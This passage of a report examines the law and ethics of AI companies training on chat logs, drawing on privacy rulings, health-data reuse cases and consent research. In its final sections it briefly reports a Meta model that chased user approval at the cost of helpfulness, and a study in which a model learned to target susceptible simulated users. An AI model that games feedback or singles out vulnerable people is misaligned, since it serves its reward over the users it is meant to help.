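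The post drew on older cases, including the FTC's 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning, the company behind the reading course Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old promise. The post's warning isn't a binding rule, but the ban it interprets is law, and since the Everalbum case the FTC has shown that it may seek the deletion of models as well as data.

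The company in the earlier example used chats only to answer users for two years, then announced training in June. The GDPR's test depends on the purpose for which it collected the old chats, and the FTC's on what it had led people to believe. A promise never to train would bind the company, but if it had said nothing about training, users might have a much weaker complaint. Anthropic's 2025 change was much safer on this point than an unannounced amendment, because Anthropic notified users in the app and by email and limited the new terms to new or resumed chats.

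State laws add rights, though few were written with chatbots in mind. King and colleagues treat the CCPA as the broadest. It lets Californians find out what a company has collected, correct or delete it, opt out of its sale or sharing, and limit the use of sensitive data. A company that trains its own model doesn't obviously sell or share the data, so the best-known opt-out may not apply. The right to limit the use of sensitive data seems more likely to cover conversation B, but the CCPA exempts data that a company doesn't use to infer characteristics about the person. A developer could argue that it uses the conversation to learn how to reply to ill people in general, not to infer anything about this person.

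California's list of sensitive data also includes the contents of emails and text messages, which Article 9 does not list. That would help the friend in conversation C if she knew that an AI company had her messages.

Washington's My Health My Data Act is stricter, requiring consent for any collection of health data beyond what is necessary for a service the person has requested. It defines collection broadly enough to include other processing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The law covers information that identifies someone's mental health status, so the diagnosis in conversation B should qualify as long as the company can link it to the person. Training on the message isn't necessary to answer it, so a company would have to get consent first or show that it had truly de-identified the conversation.

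Anthropic has a policy for states with such laws, but describes it as applying to users who connect outside health apps to Claude. A user who types a diagnosis discloses much the same information, and the Washington definition does not depend on whether the information arrives through an app.

Maryland's privacy law is stricter still about sensitive data. A company may process it only where strictly necessary for a product or service the person has requested, and as written, the law makes no exception for consent to training. This protects people who agree to consent requests without reading them, but it might also stop a willing patient from contributing a conversation to make an assistant kinder.

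Other state laws require only disclosure. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. King and colleagues expect it to have limited effect because the summaries are high-level and the law is hard to enforce. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to state whether they use personal data to train large language models. California's law on companion chatbots covers matters such as telling users that they are talking to an AI and responding to suicidal thoughts, but a company can comply with it and still train on everything users write.

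### China: separate consent for human-like services

China's Personal Information Protection Law has no equivalent of legitimate interest. A company must usually get consent or show that the processing is necessary for a contract or another reason listed in the law. Sensitive data need separate consent, which means the person agrees to that use on its own and not as part of a package.

Under Chinese technical requirements for generative AI in general, published in February 2024, a provider that trains on users' input should keep a record of their authorisation and offer a convenient way to turn such training off, no more than four clicks from the main screen. This opt-out requirement is more concrete than anything in the GDPR. It would be easy to test, and it would rule out a setting that users can reach only through a chain of policies. It doesn't solve the problem of defaults, since many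 people will never touch the switch.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services, which simulate a human personality and way of communicating and interact with users emotionally. The draft barred providers from training on users' interaction data or sensitive personal information without separate consent, unless another law or regulation allowed it. The draft is not binding, and providers' current obligations to users depend on the wording of the final measures.

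The draft is still instructive because its consent rule depends on the type of service. All interactions with a companion character would need separate consent, including expressions of affection, anger or boredom that reveal nothing in a special category. Article 9 of the GDPR instead requires a company to determine whether a particular message reveals an illness or a belief. The draft would avoid most of the sorting that the Belgian decision requires, and it would cover typed expressions of emotion that neither Article 9 nor the AI Act specifically protects.

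The draft's weakness is that it is hard to say which services count as human-like. Conversation A is with a coding assistant and would probably fall outside the draft. Conversation B might be with a general assistant that has no invented personality but comforts people when they are upset. A rule that covers only products sold as companions would miss many of the conversations that most need protection, but one that covers any assistant that can sound sympathetic would apply to nearly every chatbot.

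Microsoft has avoided such questions for now by not training on data from Copilot users in mainland China, South Korea, Brazil, Israel, Nigeria or Vietnam. It says it may extend training to some of these countries gradually, to make sure it complies with local law.

### South Korea: the Scatter Lab case

South Korea provides a clear example of what can happen when a company trains a chatbot on intimate messages. Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analysed people's relationships. Users uploaded their private conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, and the apps assessed, for example, how much the other person liked them. In December 2020 the company launched Iruda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old woman, trained on these messages.

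South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The company's chatbot, Iruda, drew its replies from a database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, so it could send a stranger a sentence that someone had written to a partner. Scatter Lab withdrew Iruda in January 2021, within weeks of its launch, after complaints about privacy and about the chatbot's offensive remarks on minorities.

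The company argued that users had consented by logging in, which meant accepting the apps' privacy policies, and those policies mentioned the development of new services. The commission rejected this in April 2021. It found that logging in to a relationship app didn't show that people agreed to the use of their messages for Iruda, and that they couldn't reasonably have expected it. A policy that mentioned "improving our services" would probably have failed for the same reason. The reasoning is close to the European rules on vague purposes and bundled consent, although the commission was applying Korean law.

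Unlike Iruda, today's assistants normally generate their replies instead of choosing them from a database of other people's sentences, so they are much less likely to repeat a user's words intact. This reduces the risk of disclosure but doesn't affect the commission's finding about purpose, which would have been the same even if Iruda had never repeated a message.

Each uploaded conversation had at least two participants, and only one of them needed to have installed the app. A participant who hadn't installed it was in a similar position to the friend in conversation C.

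The commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $93,000 at the time), or roughly 170 won (15 US cents) for each affected user. A group of users also sued. In June 2025, more than four years after Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot, the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded some of them between 100,000 and 400,000 won each (about $75 to $300), with more for those whose sensitive information was involved.

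## What the reuse of health records teaches

Scatter Lab's users uploaded their messages to find out whether someone liked them, and the company used the messages to build a chatbot. Patients give doctors information for an equally narrow purpose, to get treatment, and researchers, governments and companies have wanted to reuse it for decades. In health policy, secondary use means using care records for research, planning or product development. Disputes about secondary use are older and better documented than those about chatbots, and they raise the same question of when an organisation may reuse confidential information without asking the people who gave it.

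### Two plans for England's GP records

In 2013 the National Health Service (NHS) in England announced care.data, a plan to copy coded information from general practitioners' records into a central database every month and link it with hospital records. Patients could opt out. In January 2014 the NHS sent 26.5 million households a leaflet that didn't name the programme or include an opt-out form. Fewer than a third of adults in a BBC poll remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that a predecessor of the agency in charge had supplied 13 years of hospital data on 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, which used the data for work on insurance. NHS England postponed the collection, tried to restart it in a few areas, and abandoned the programme in July 2016.

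More than a million people had opted out by then. For a long time the agency didn't apply about 700,000 of the objections, because it hadn't worked out how to do so without disrupting services such as invitations to cancer screening. The people who had objected couldn't see that their objections hadn't been applied, just as a chatbot user who turns off a training switch can't see whether the company has acted on it.

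The NHS tried again in May 2021, announcing that it would start collecting pseudonymised GP data on about 55 million patients on 1 July. That left people about seven weeks to hear of the plan and object. More than a million registered an opt-out in June alone, and in July the government dropped the start date. It promised not to begin until it could delete the data of people who opted out later and give researchers a secure environment to work in, and until the public knew about the plan.

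People who opted out in 2021 in anger over one badly explained plan also removed their records from unrelated studies, because the opt-out covers many kinds of research and planning.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began sending Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. The records were for testing Streams, an app DeepMind was building to alert doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. Most of the patients had no kidney problem.

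The trust argued that patients had implicitly consented because the app was for their direct care. In July 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken data protection law. Testing an app is different from treating the patients whose records are used to test it. The trust had not told patients enough, patients would not have expected the transfer, and the trust could not justify using so many records. The ICO did not fine the trust and allowed it to keep using Streams, but required it to establish a proper legal basis for future tests and commission an audit.

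Streams used a fixed formula, and DeepMind did not train an AI model on the records. The case is still relevant to chat data because an AI company could also argue that building a better product is part of serving the people who supplied the data. The ICO distinguished between helping one patient and building a tool for patients in general. The CJEU was more lenient about Digi's test database, but that database held subscribers' details, while the Royal Free's records contained medical histories.

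A former patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024 because the patients' circumstances varied too much to show that every one had a viable claim. Chatbot users bringing a similar claim in an English court would face the same obstacle, because some share recipes and others share diagnoses, and training on their conversations does not wrong them all in the same way.

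### Foresight and the Covid data

Foresight is closer to chatbot training because it is a generative model. It predicts the next event in a medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), NIHR Maudsley BRC's launch announcement, gives hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses as examples. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model on de-identified records of about 57 million people, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. They trained it in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a platform for analysing records under controlled conditions.

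GPs had supplied some of the records for Covid-19 research. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known that the data were training an AI model. Their joint committee asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the ICO. NHS England replied that strict controls kept the data secure, but agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, did not want data "used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The project was still on hold in July 2026.

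NHS England says the project aims to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, which connects it somewhat with Covid. But a model that predicts heart attacks across the population is much broader than what most people would understand by Covid research. The doctors complained mainly about purpose and about who had known, which better security would not have addressed.

The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO that it was unclear whether the partner universities knew if the project met their own legal and ethical obligations. The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) points out that the team had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment before the pause, and asks what the claims of success in the launch publicity were based on. The group is strongly partisan, but this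 is a fair question. It also argues that researchers should take only their findings out of such an environment and leave the model inside, because a large model may contain patient data that nobody can check for.

The government has since opened the same Covid dataset to other research on stricter terms. Doctors' representatives had warned that reusing it without asking patients could damage trust (Digital Health, *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research*, 2025). Under directions issued in February 2026, a study can receive a person's GP data only if that person, or someone acting for them, has explicitly consented to sharing data with that study (Pulse, *GP patient data to be made available for research*). NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* calls this "a new purpose" for data it already holds. A chatbot company could do the same with its old logs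 by keeping them for chat history and training only on the conversations of people who had joined a named project.

### The Havasupai blood samples

From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from more than 200 members of the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. The donors understood that the research was about diabetes, but the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins.

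A member of the tribe learned about these studies in 2003, when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe sued. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the form had permitted the research.

Removing names would not have prevented this harm, because a study of where the Havasupai came from affects all of them, including those who never gave blood. Similarly, training a model on the conversations of people with depression may change how the assistant treats everyone who mentions depression, even if they opted out.

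### Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose trained volunteers text with people in crisis, some of whom are thinking about suicide. Its chief executive, Trujillo (2025), writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* that it has handled nearly 10 million conversations since 2013. This case is the closest to conversation B because a company used conversations with people in distress to build AI that interprets emotion.

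The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding board member, describes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) how the organisation added uses for the messages one at a time. The service had to store messages so that one counsellor could take over from another. Supervisors reviewed them to give counsellors feedback. The organisation then used them to improve the training of new counsellors and to decide whom to answer first when too many people were waiting. It later let outside researchers study them.

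At each step boyd asked whether the use would help the next person in crisis. She thought it ethical to train counsellors on the conversations without explicit consent, and unethical not to, because better counsellors help more people. She writes that "a ToS is not consent", since she knew that nobody in crisis would read the terms of service.

*Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) quotes a 2015 talk in which the co-founder Nancy Lublin described combinations of words in people's messages that prompted counsellors to ask about self-harm or drugs. She said another combination meant that the person was questioning whether they were gay. Under the CJEU's rulings, an inference like that would be sensitive data.

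From February 2016, the mental health helpline Crisis Text Line promised on its web page for researchers that it would never share data for commercial use: "Never ever ever." The promise had disappeared from the site by 29 July 2017, according to a former volunteer, Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*. Public records show that a for-profit company, Loris.ai, was formed that November and received a licence to use the helpline's de-identified transcripts on 10 January 2018. The same person was chief executive of both organisations. Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand the sentiment in a chat, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

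The board agreed partly because donations were hard to secure, and large technology companies were sending people in crisis to the service while contributing little or nothing towards the cost. The board had refused to sell data outright, and kept a significant share in Loris that might one day pay for the helpline. boyd herself voted for the company because it might teach counsellors' skills to more people, so that fewer would need a crisis line. Knowing what she knows now, she would vote against it.

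Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line at first defended itself, partly by citing academic work on its data sharing. Three days later it ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete the data. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, it added that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. A member of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, asked the FTC to investigate. Trujillo writes that the organisation required Loris to return or delete the data and made no financial gain from the relationship. She does not mention deletion of the models or software Loris had built with the data, the remedy the FTC had obtained against Everalbum a year earlier.

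Critics disagree about what was wrong. Reierson focuses on consent. He argues that people in an active crisis are unlikely to be able to protect their own interests, that some of them are children, and that the transcripts also contain the words of volunteers like him. Trujillo replies that every texter receives a link to the privacy policy, must accept it to use the service, and can have their data deleted by texting DELETE. This is easier than any deletion process a chatbot company offers, but it only helps people who know about it, and a link does little to inform someone who needs help immediately.

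The privacy group EPIC (2022) argues that neither better anonymisation nor clearer terms could justify extracting commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments. But EPIC had supported sharing scrubbed data with academic researchers, and in 2018 it had praised Crisis Text Line as a model steward of personal data.

Eysenbach, who edits the journal that published the academic work, suggests that the main mistake may have been to promise no commercial sharing and then share data commercially. He treats Loris as separate from the research programme described in *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019), and writes that the controversial sharing came after the paper. By Reierson's dates, however, Loris received its licence a year before the paper appeared, so a company already had access for commercial purposes while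 readers were learning about safeguards for non-commercial research.

Those safeguards included review by outside experts and university ethics boards. In Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025), *Authors' Reply*, most of the original team maintain that the research was ethically sound. They also say that nobody on the data advisory board knew about Loris, and an ethics committee can judge only what the organisation shows it.

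The same terms of service covered counsellor training and academic research, so weak consent alone does not explain the outcry. Research on the conversations continues. *Cornell researchers track how crisis counselors learn from difficult conversations* (2026) describes a method for studying how volunteers respond when a conversation starts to go badly, so that the service can offer extra training to those who need it. Loris, however, mainly benefited businesses and their customers, which the organisation had specifically promised would not happen.

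An AI company cannot easily make the same distinction. Training an assistant to reply more kindly to the person in conversation B resembles training a counsellor. But if the company also sells the model to businesses, they may soon use the same parameters to calm customers whose parcels are late. Crisis Text Line could end its relationship with Loris and keep training its volunteers, but a developer with a single general-purpose model has no separate product to drop.

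### The European Health Data Space

Regulation 2025/327 on the European Health Data Space, in force since 26 March 2025, created an EU system for the secondary use of health data that does not depend on each patient's consent. It sets out in advance what people may do with the data and requires a public authority to check each project.

Permitted purposes include public health, policy-making, official statistics, teaching, improving care, and health-related scientific research. Research can include developing products and training AI systems, and companies may apply for access. Nobody may use the records to make decisions that harm the people concerned, such as refusing them a job or charging them more for insurance. Advertising and developing harmful products, including products designed to be addictive, are also forbidden.

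An applicant has to tell a health data access body, the national authority for such requests, what it wants to find out and which data it needs. The authority normally has three months to decide. If it grants a permit, it obtains the data from hospitals and other holders and makes them available in a secure processing environment. The applicant gets anonymised data unless the project needs pseudonymised records. It can take only non-personal results out of the environment, and it must publish its findings within 18 months of finishing. A company that wanted to take out a trained model would therefore have to show that the model contained no personal data, which is hard to prove for a large model.

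People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. An opt-out does not affect permits the authority has already granted, and countries may override it for certain public-interest work. The Regulation starts to apply in March 2027, most of its rules on secondary use in March 2029, and those on some kinds of data, such as genetic data, in March 2031. Nobody yet knows whether the authorities will examine applications carefully or approve them routinely.

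A general-purpose assistant probably falls outside this system, even when a user types in a diagnosis, because the rules are aimed at the health sector and makers of wellness apps. The list of purposes is still a useful model for chat data. It would allow research on how to answer people with a new diagnosis, but would forbid using conversation B for advertising. The ban on addictive products might also stop a company from using the conversation to learn how to bring distressed people back every evening.

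The opt-out would transfer less well to chatbot conversations. Health systems can usually use an identity number to find a patient's records across databases. The friend in conversation C has no such number in a chatbot's logs, so a company could not find her messages even if she had objected in advance.

### Who is missing when people have to agree

Researchers often oppose consent requirements because the people who agree may differ from those who don't. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho et al., 2009) reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for permission to use their records. Of about 161,600 eligible patients, 67% agreed. Those who agreed differed from the rest in characteristics such as age, sex, race, education, income and health, but the size and direction of the differences varied between studies. Researchers therefore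 can't correct for them with a standard formula.

Requiring consent can severely skew health data. Tu and colleagues (2004), in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network*, found that only 39% of eligible patients joined a stroke registry in its first phase and 51% in its second. The death rate in hospital was 6.9% among patients who joined and 21.7% among those who didn't. Many of the sickest patients had died or left before a nurse could ask them, or were too ill to decide, so the registry made strokes look much less deadly than they are.

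A later review, *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data in Scientific Research* (De Man et al., 2023), found more encouraging results for asking patients. In studies that used an opt-in, 84% of patients agreed on average. Those who agreed were more likely to be men and to have higher incomes and more education. In the only study that tried both methods, 21% of patients took part under an opt-in and 96% under an opt-out. Opt-in rates varied widely, and much probably depends on who asks and how, since a patient may trust a nurse at their own hospital more than a pop-up from a technology company.

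These findings support the claim that requiring consent changes who is in the sample, but they do not show that the change always matters. It matters greatly when estimating a death rate and perhaps very little when studying how a drug affects the liver. AI companies would have to measure how much selection affects their own training data before using it as an argument against asking for consent. The stroke registry also suggests that they should worry about users in the worst condition, who may be the least likely to answer a request.

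### How far chats resemble health records

Societies let researchers reuse what patients told their doctors, often without individual consent, because independent bodies supervise the research and it helps the public. The argument from health records is that AI companies should have similar freedom to reuse chats if chats are similar to those records. Whether they are similar depends on how people come to disclose the information, what the reuse achieves, who checks it, who profits and who learns the results.

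Some chats are more intimate than a patient's medical file. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after disclosing her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Medical records would not contain such a disclosure. Other chats, like conversation A, contain nothing the user would mind a stranger reading.

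The trainee GP Ali (2026) writes in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that doctors learn at medical school that confidentiality is a fundamental value, and a doctor who betrays a confidence can lose the right to practise. A chatbot company has duties under data protection law and its own promises, but no comparable professional duty. This makes the comparison with health records less favourable to the company, because people who confide with less protection have not agreed to wider reuse by doing so.

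Training can benefit the public, most clearly when it makes an assistant safer or kinder to people who are ill, but the benefit is harder to establish than in good medical research. The RECOVERY trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved the lives of some people with severe Covid, and doctors changed what they prescribed. Meta found that training a model on users' heart reactions earned it more hearts but made it less helpful. A developer who cites public benefit to justify training should have to name the improvement and measure it, as a medical researcher would. Few of the published experiments on user feedback would meet that standard for people in distress.

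Chat data differ most from health records in their oversight. Under the European Health Data Space, a public authority decides whether an applicant can use data that someone else holds. An AI company holds the logs, decides to train on them, trains the model and judges the result. It may have an internal review board, as Meta did, but the company appoints that board and can ignore it. The health cases show that even outside supervision fails if people don't know what is happening, as with the advisers to Crisis Text Line. In England, GPs could challenge Foresight partly because each practice is legally the controller of its patients' records. Ali fears that the Health Bill of May 2026 would shift that control from clinicians to politicians. Chatbot users have no equivalent of a GP, someone with both a duty to them and authority over the data.

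Profit distinguishes the two less clearly, since drug companies also make money from research on patients and the EU's new system is open to businesses. Still, people are more suspicious of commercial users, according to research that Eysenbach cites, and the Loris affair suggests that the suspicion grows when the product is unrelated to the reason people sought help. A chatbot company can partly answer this suspicion because its users may get a better assistant in return. Someone in conversation B who never opens the app again gets no benefit, but the same is true of a patient whose records help to treat others.

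Medical researchers are also expected to publish, so a hospital that contributed no data can use their findings. AI companies publish some of their methods, but what a model has learned from users mostly stays in parameters that only the company can use. Companies could share much more without releasing any conversations. If a company analyzed chats with users' consent and found that newly diagnosed people often feel blamed by brisk lists of advice, doctors and other developers could use that finding.

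## Whether lawful reuse can still wrong the user

Even if a chatbot company obeys every applicable rule, the person in conversation B might still feel wronged on learning what it did with their words. That feeling could be mistaken. A company can also wrong people who never find out, just as someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend even if nothing comes of it. Training rarely has a visible effect on any one user, so the moral question is more about how the company treated people than whether it left them worse off.

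Three arguments hold that reuse can wrong the user. A fourth holds that users owe developers some of their conversations.

### The terms on which people speak

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, presented in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as medicine or friendship. Privacy in this sense does not require secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Consent is one possible term, and others include confidentiality, sale and legal compulsion. A patient who describes a rash to a doctor loses no privacy, but if the doctor then tells the patient's employer, both the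 recipient and the terms have changed.

Applied to chatbots, the argument runs:

1. People confide in a chatbot under norms that suit what they are doing, such as asking for advice or comfort.
2. A company that trains on the conversation uses their words on terms those norms do not allow.
3. Breaking such norms wrongs the speaker, unless the new practice is better for the people affected, for wider moral values and for the purposes of the setting.
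4. Training on intimate conversations often fails that test.
5. So it often wrongs the speaker, even when it is lawful.

Under the third premise, Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms, but a better practice can override them. In medicine, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which harms their own health and other people's. The same concern for health can justify telling officials about a patient's infectious disease against the patient's wishes.

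The most serious objection is to the second premise. The company had to receive the message to answer it. If it then trains a model automatically on its own logs, nobody new receives anything, and the subject, sender and type of information stay the same. Contextual integrity gives clear grounds for objecting to sending conversation B to contractors, but much weaker grounds for objecting to training that no human watches.

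Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add a sixth feature, the use of the information, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. The addition seems unavoidable for chat logs. One could instead write the use into the terms, as in "only to answer me", but the argument would still depend on purpose.

Companies may also say that chatbots are too new to have settled norms, or that their services set the norms by teaching people what to expect. Nissenbaum no longer thinks an evaluation needs an older practice for comparison. She answers the second claim in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), which discusses a White House proposal that companies should respect the context in which people provide data. Google had argued that new internet services change what consumers expect. She replies that respecting context changes nothing if a company's business model defines the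 context. She wants "context" to mean a social domain, such as health or education. A general-purpose assistant belongs to no single domain, so the norms would have to depend on the conversation. Conversation A belongs to work, and conversation B is closer to health care or friendship.

### Do users care about the purpose?

If use matters as much as this suggests, people should object to some uses more than others. Tran, Lu and colleagues tested this on 300 American ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the topic of the conversations, whether anyone had asked or told the user, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying details.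 Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, both on 100-point scales.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on appropriateness, in points | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody informed the user, instead of asking for consent | −4.15 | Yes |
| Someone informed the user, instead of asking for consent | −0.37 | No |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | Yes |
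| Conversations not anonymous | −1.36 | Yes |
| Purpose: training future AI models, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −0.38 | No |
| Purpose: personalising advertising, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −0.71 | No |
| Recipient: a big tech company, instead of a hospital | +1.28 | No |

Neither the purpose nor the recipient had a detectable effect on either scale. For advertising, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about −3.0 to +1.6 points, so a large average difference is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

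Even with safeguards, people did not approve of the sharing. When the recipient was a hospital, the predicted rating was 41, still below the midpoint, if consent was requested and the chats were anonymous and had no identifying details. Without those three safeguards, it fell to about 34. Participants seem to have disliked the sharing of their chats in general, and the safeguards reduced that dislike slightly.

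These results count against the view that users' objections to reuse depend mainly on its purpose. They also lend some support to companies that rely on notice, since informing people scored about as well as asking them. But the scenario did not include whether the user had agreed when asked, and it was based on the notice having reached them, which a line in a help page often doesn't.

The study also did not test the central case, in which a chatbot's developer trains on its own logs. Every scenario involved sharing conversations with another organisation, so participants may have seen a breach before they considered the purpose. The analysis estimated the effect of each detail separately, whereas contextual integrity predicts that the details matter in combination. People might accept sending health conversations to a hospital but not to an insurer, and think the reverse about conversations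 on a legal claim. Averaging over all topics could hide both reactions. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate more complex flows without risking false positives, and that they are more likely to have missed real effects than to have found false ones. The scenarios were hypothetical, and all the participants lived in the United States.

Other answers from the same people suggest that use does matter. Their average willingness to give a chatbot access to their chat history for more personalised replies was 63 out of 100. Their average willingness to let someone use it to make their social media posts more popular was 27. The researchers added these questions after registering their original plan, and the wording differed, but a 36-point gap is hard to explain if people are indifferent to use. The researchers modelled the survey partly on *Measuring Americans’ Comfort With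 Research Uses of Their Social Media Data* (Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton, 2021), which found that the purpose, the researcher's field and the type of content all affected how comfortable Facebook users felt. In health care, one study covered by *A systematic literature review of attitudes towards secondary use and sharing* found little support for using people's information for marketing or profit.

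People therefore probably care in some settings about what their data is used for, but for chatbots there is stronger evidence that they care about being told and having their names removed. These surveys can't show whether a use is wrong, because most people might not mind a practice that seriously wrongs the few who confide in a chatbot about an illness.

### Can terms of service stand in for consent?

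Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, such as a surgeon cutting a patient open. But people can waive only their own claims, so the user in conversation C cannot consent for the friend. People also consent only to what they could reasonably have understood. A 2012 experiment on Facebook is a test case for whether terms of service can meet that condition.

For one week in January, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people. For one group, it left out some friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another, some that contained negative words. For comparison groups, it left out posts at random. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and that the opposite happened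 when people saw fewer negative posts. The researchers wrote that all users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research".

Facebook's policy in January, when the experiment ran, did not mention research, testing or analysis, according to the privacy group EPIC's *In re*. Facebook added those uses in May, four months after the experiment. Vincent (2014) reported in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* that the company said users had consented by accepting the policy, whether or not it used the word "research".

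Verma (2014), editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, noted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the American rules on research with human subjects. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked at the time, had confirmed that its review programme did not cover the project, because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's practices might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. He was describing a possible moral failure that those research rules did not forbid. Whether Facebook had broken other laws was a separate question, which EPIC raised in a complaint to the FTC.

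The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and 32 other ethicists defended the Facebook experiment in *Nature*, writing that it was not an egregious breach of ethics or law. They argued that nobody gains if companies may study people privately for profit but face punishment when they publish what they learn. This is a good reason not to treat published experiments more harshly than secret ones, but it does not show that Facebook's users had agreed to take part.

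Even a user who read the whole policy could not have learned that Facebook might remove cheerful posts to see how users reacted. The people responsible also misjudged what users would accept. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) write in *Unexpected expectations* that the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook. Critics also objected that the study had lacked meaningful outside ethical review, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. Such a review might have caught the problem.

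Today's chatbot companies are in a better position than Facebook was, because many of their policies mention training. But even a clear policy only gives users notice, and they may not learn from it that a company could use their crying as a training label.

### Taking value at a vulnerable moment

The exploitation argument is about what the company gains and when it gains it:

1. Users' emotional reactions help a company build a product that it sells.
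2. The company does not pay for them.
3. Some users provide them while ill, grieving or frightened, when they are in no position to bargain.
4. Taking something valuable from people in that state, on terms the company alone has set, exploits them.
5. So training on those reactions exploits some users.

A company can reply that it already compensates users by providing the assistant. The person in conversation B received comfort, perhaps free of charge, and lost nothing they could have sold. Each conversation is also worth very little. If, hypothetically, training on a billion conversations earned a company an extra $500 million, each would be worth 50 cents. Many users might accept the exchange. When Tran and colleagues offered participants a premium subscription worth $200 a month in return for personal data, their average willingness to share chat history was 61 out of 100. It was below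 40 for search history, email and device access.

That is a good reply to the complaint about money. But the survey answers varied widely around the high average, and participants were considering an explicit offer, presumably at a calm moment. Chatbot users rarely get such an offer. Nissenbaum describes the exchange of data for services as an implicit bargain that companies assert on their own through privacy policies. The idea that the service is the payment is also less convincing for subscribers, who already pay for it. Anthropic's Pro and Max customers, for example, have the same training terms as free users.

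Paying the user would not necessarily remove the wrong. If the assistant offered the person in conversation B five dollars for the exchange just after comforting them, it would give them a financial reason to agree when they could hardly think about the consequences. The exploitation comes mainly from the timing and the one-sided terms, and the company can avoid much of it by asking later and accepting a refusal. The argument is weak for conversation A, where an annoyed programmer gets working code and hands over an error message.

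### Using feelings to move feelings

A further argument concerns what the company builds:

1. People's emotional reactions show which replies move them.
2. Training on the reactions makes a model better at moving people, including those who reacted.
3. It is wrong to use people's feelings, without their informed agreement, to build a system that can steer their feelings.
4. So training on emotional reactions without such agreement wrongs them.

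The second premise is plausible. Meta's model learned to earn more hearts, and Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out susceptible simulated users. The Facebook experiment adds evidence that text alone can influence people, although the effect was tiny. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points. Participants wrote about 200 words each on average, so that is about one fewer positive word for every five people. The researchers also counted words instead of measuring moods. A chatbot that writes to one person at length about that person's own troubles might have a stronger effect, but the experiment did not test that.

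The third premise is too broad. If it were always wrong to learn from people's feelings how to affect their feelings, nurses would be wrong to learn from patients' reactions how to break bad news, and comedians would be wrong to learn from an audience's laughter. The person in conversation B also wanted a reply that would make them feel better.

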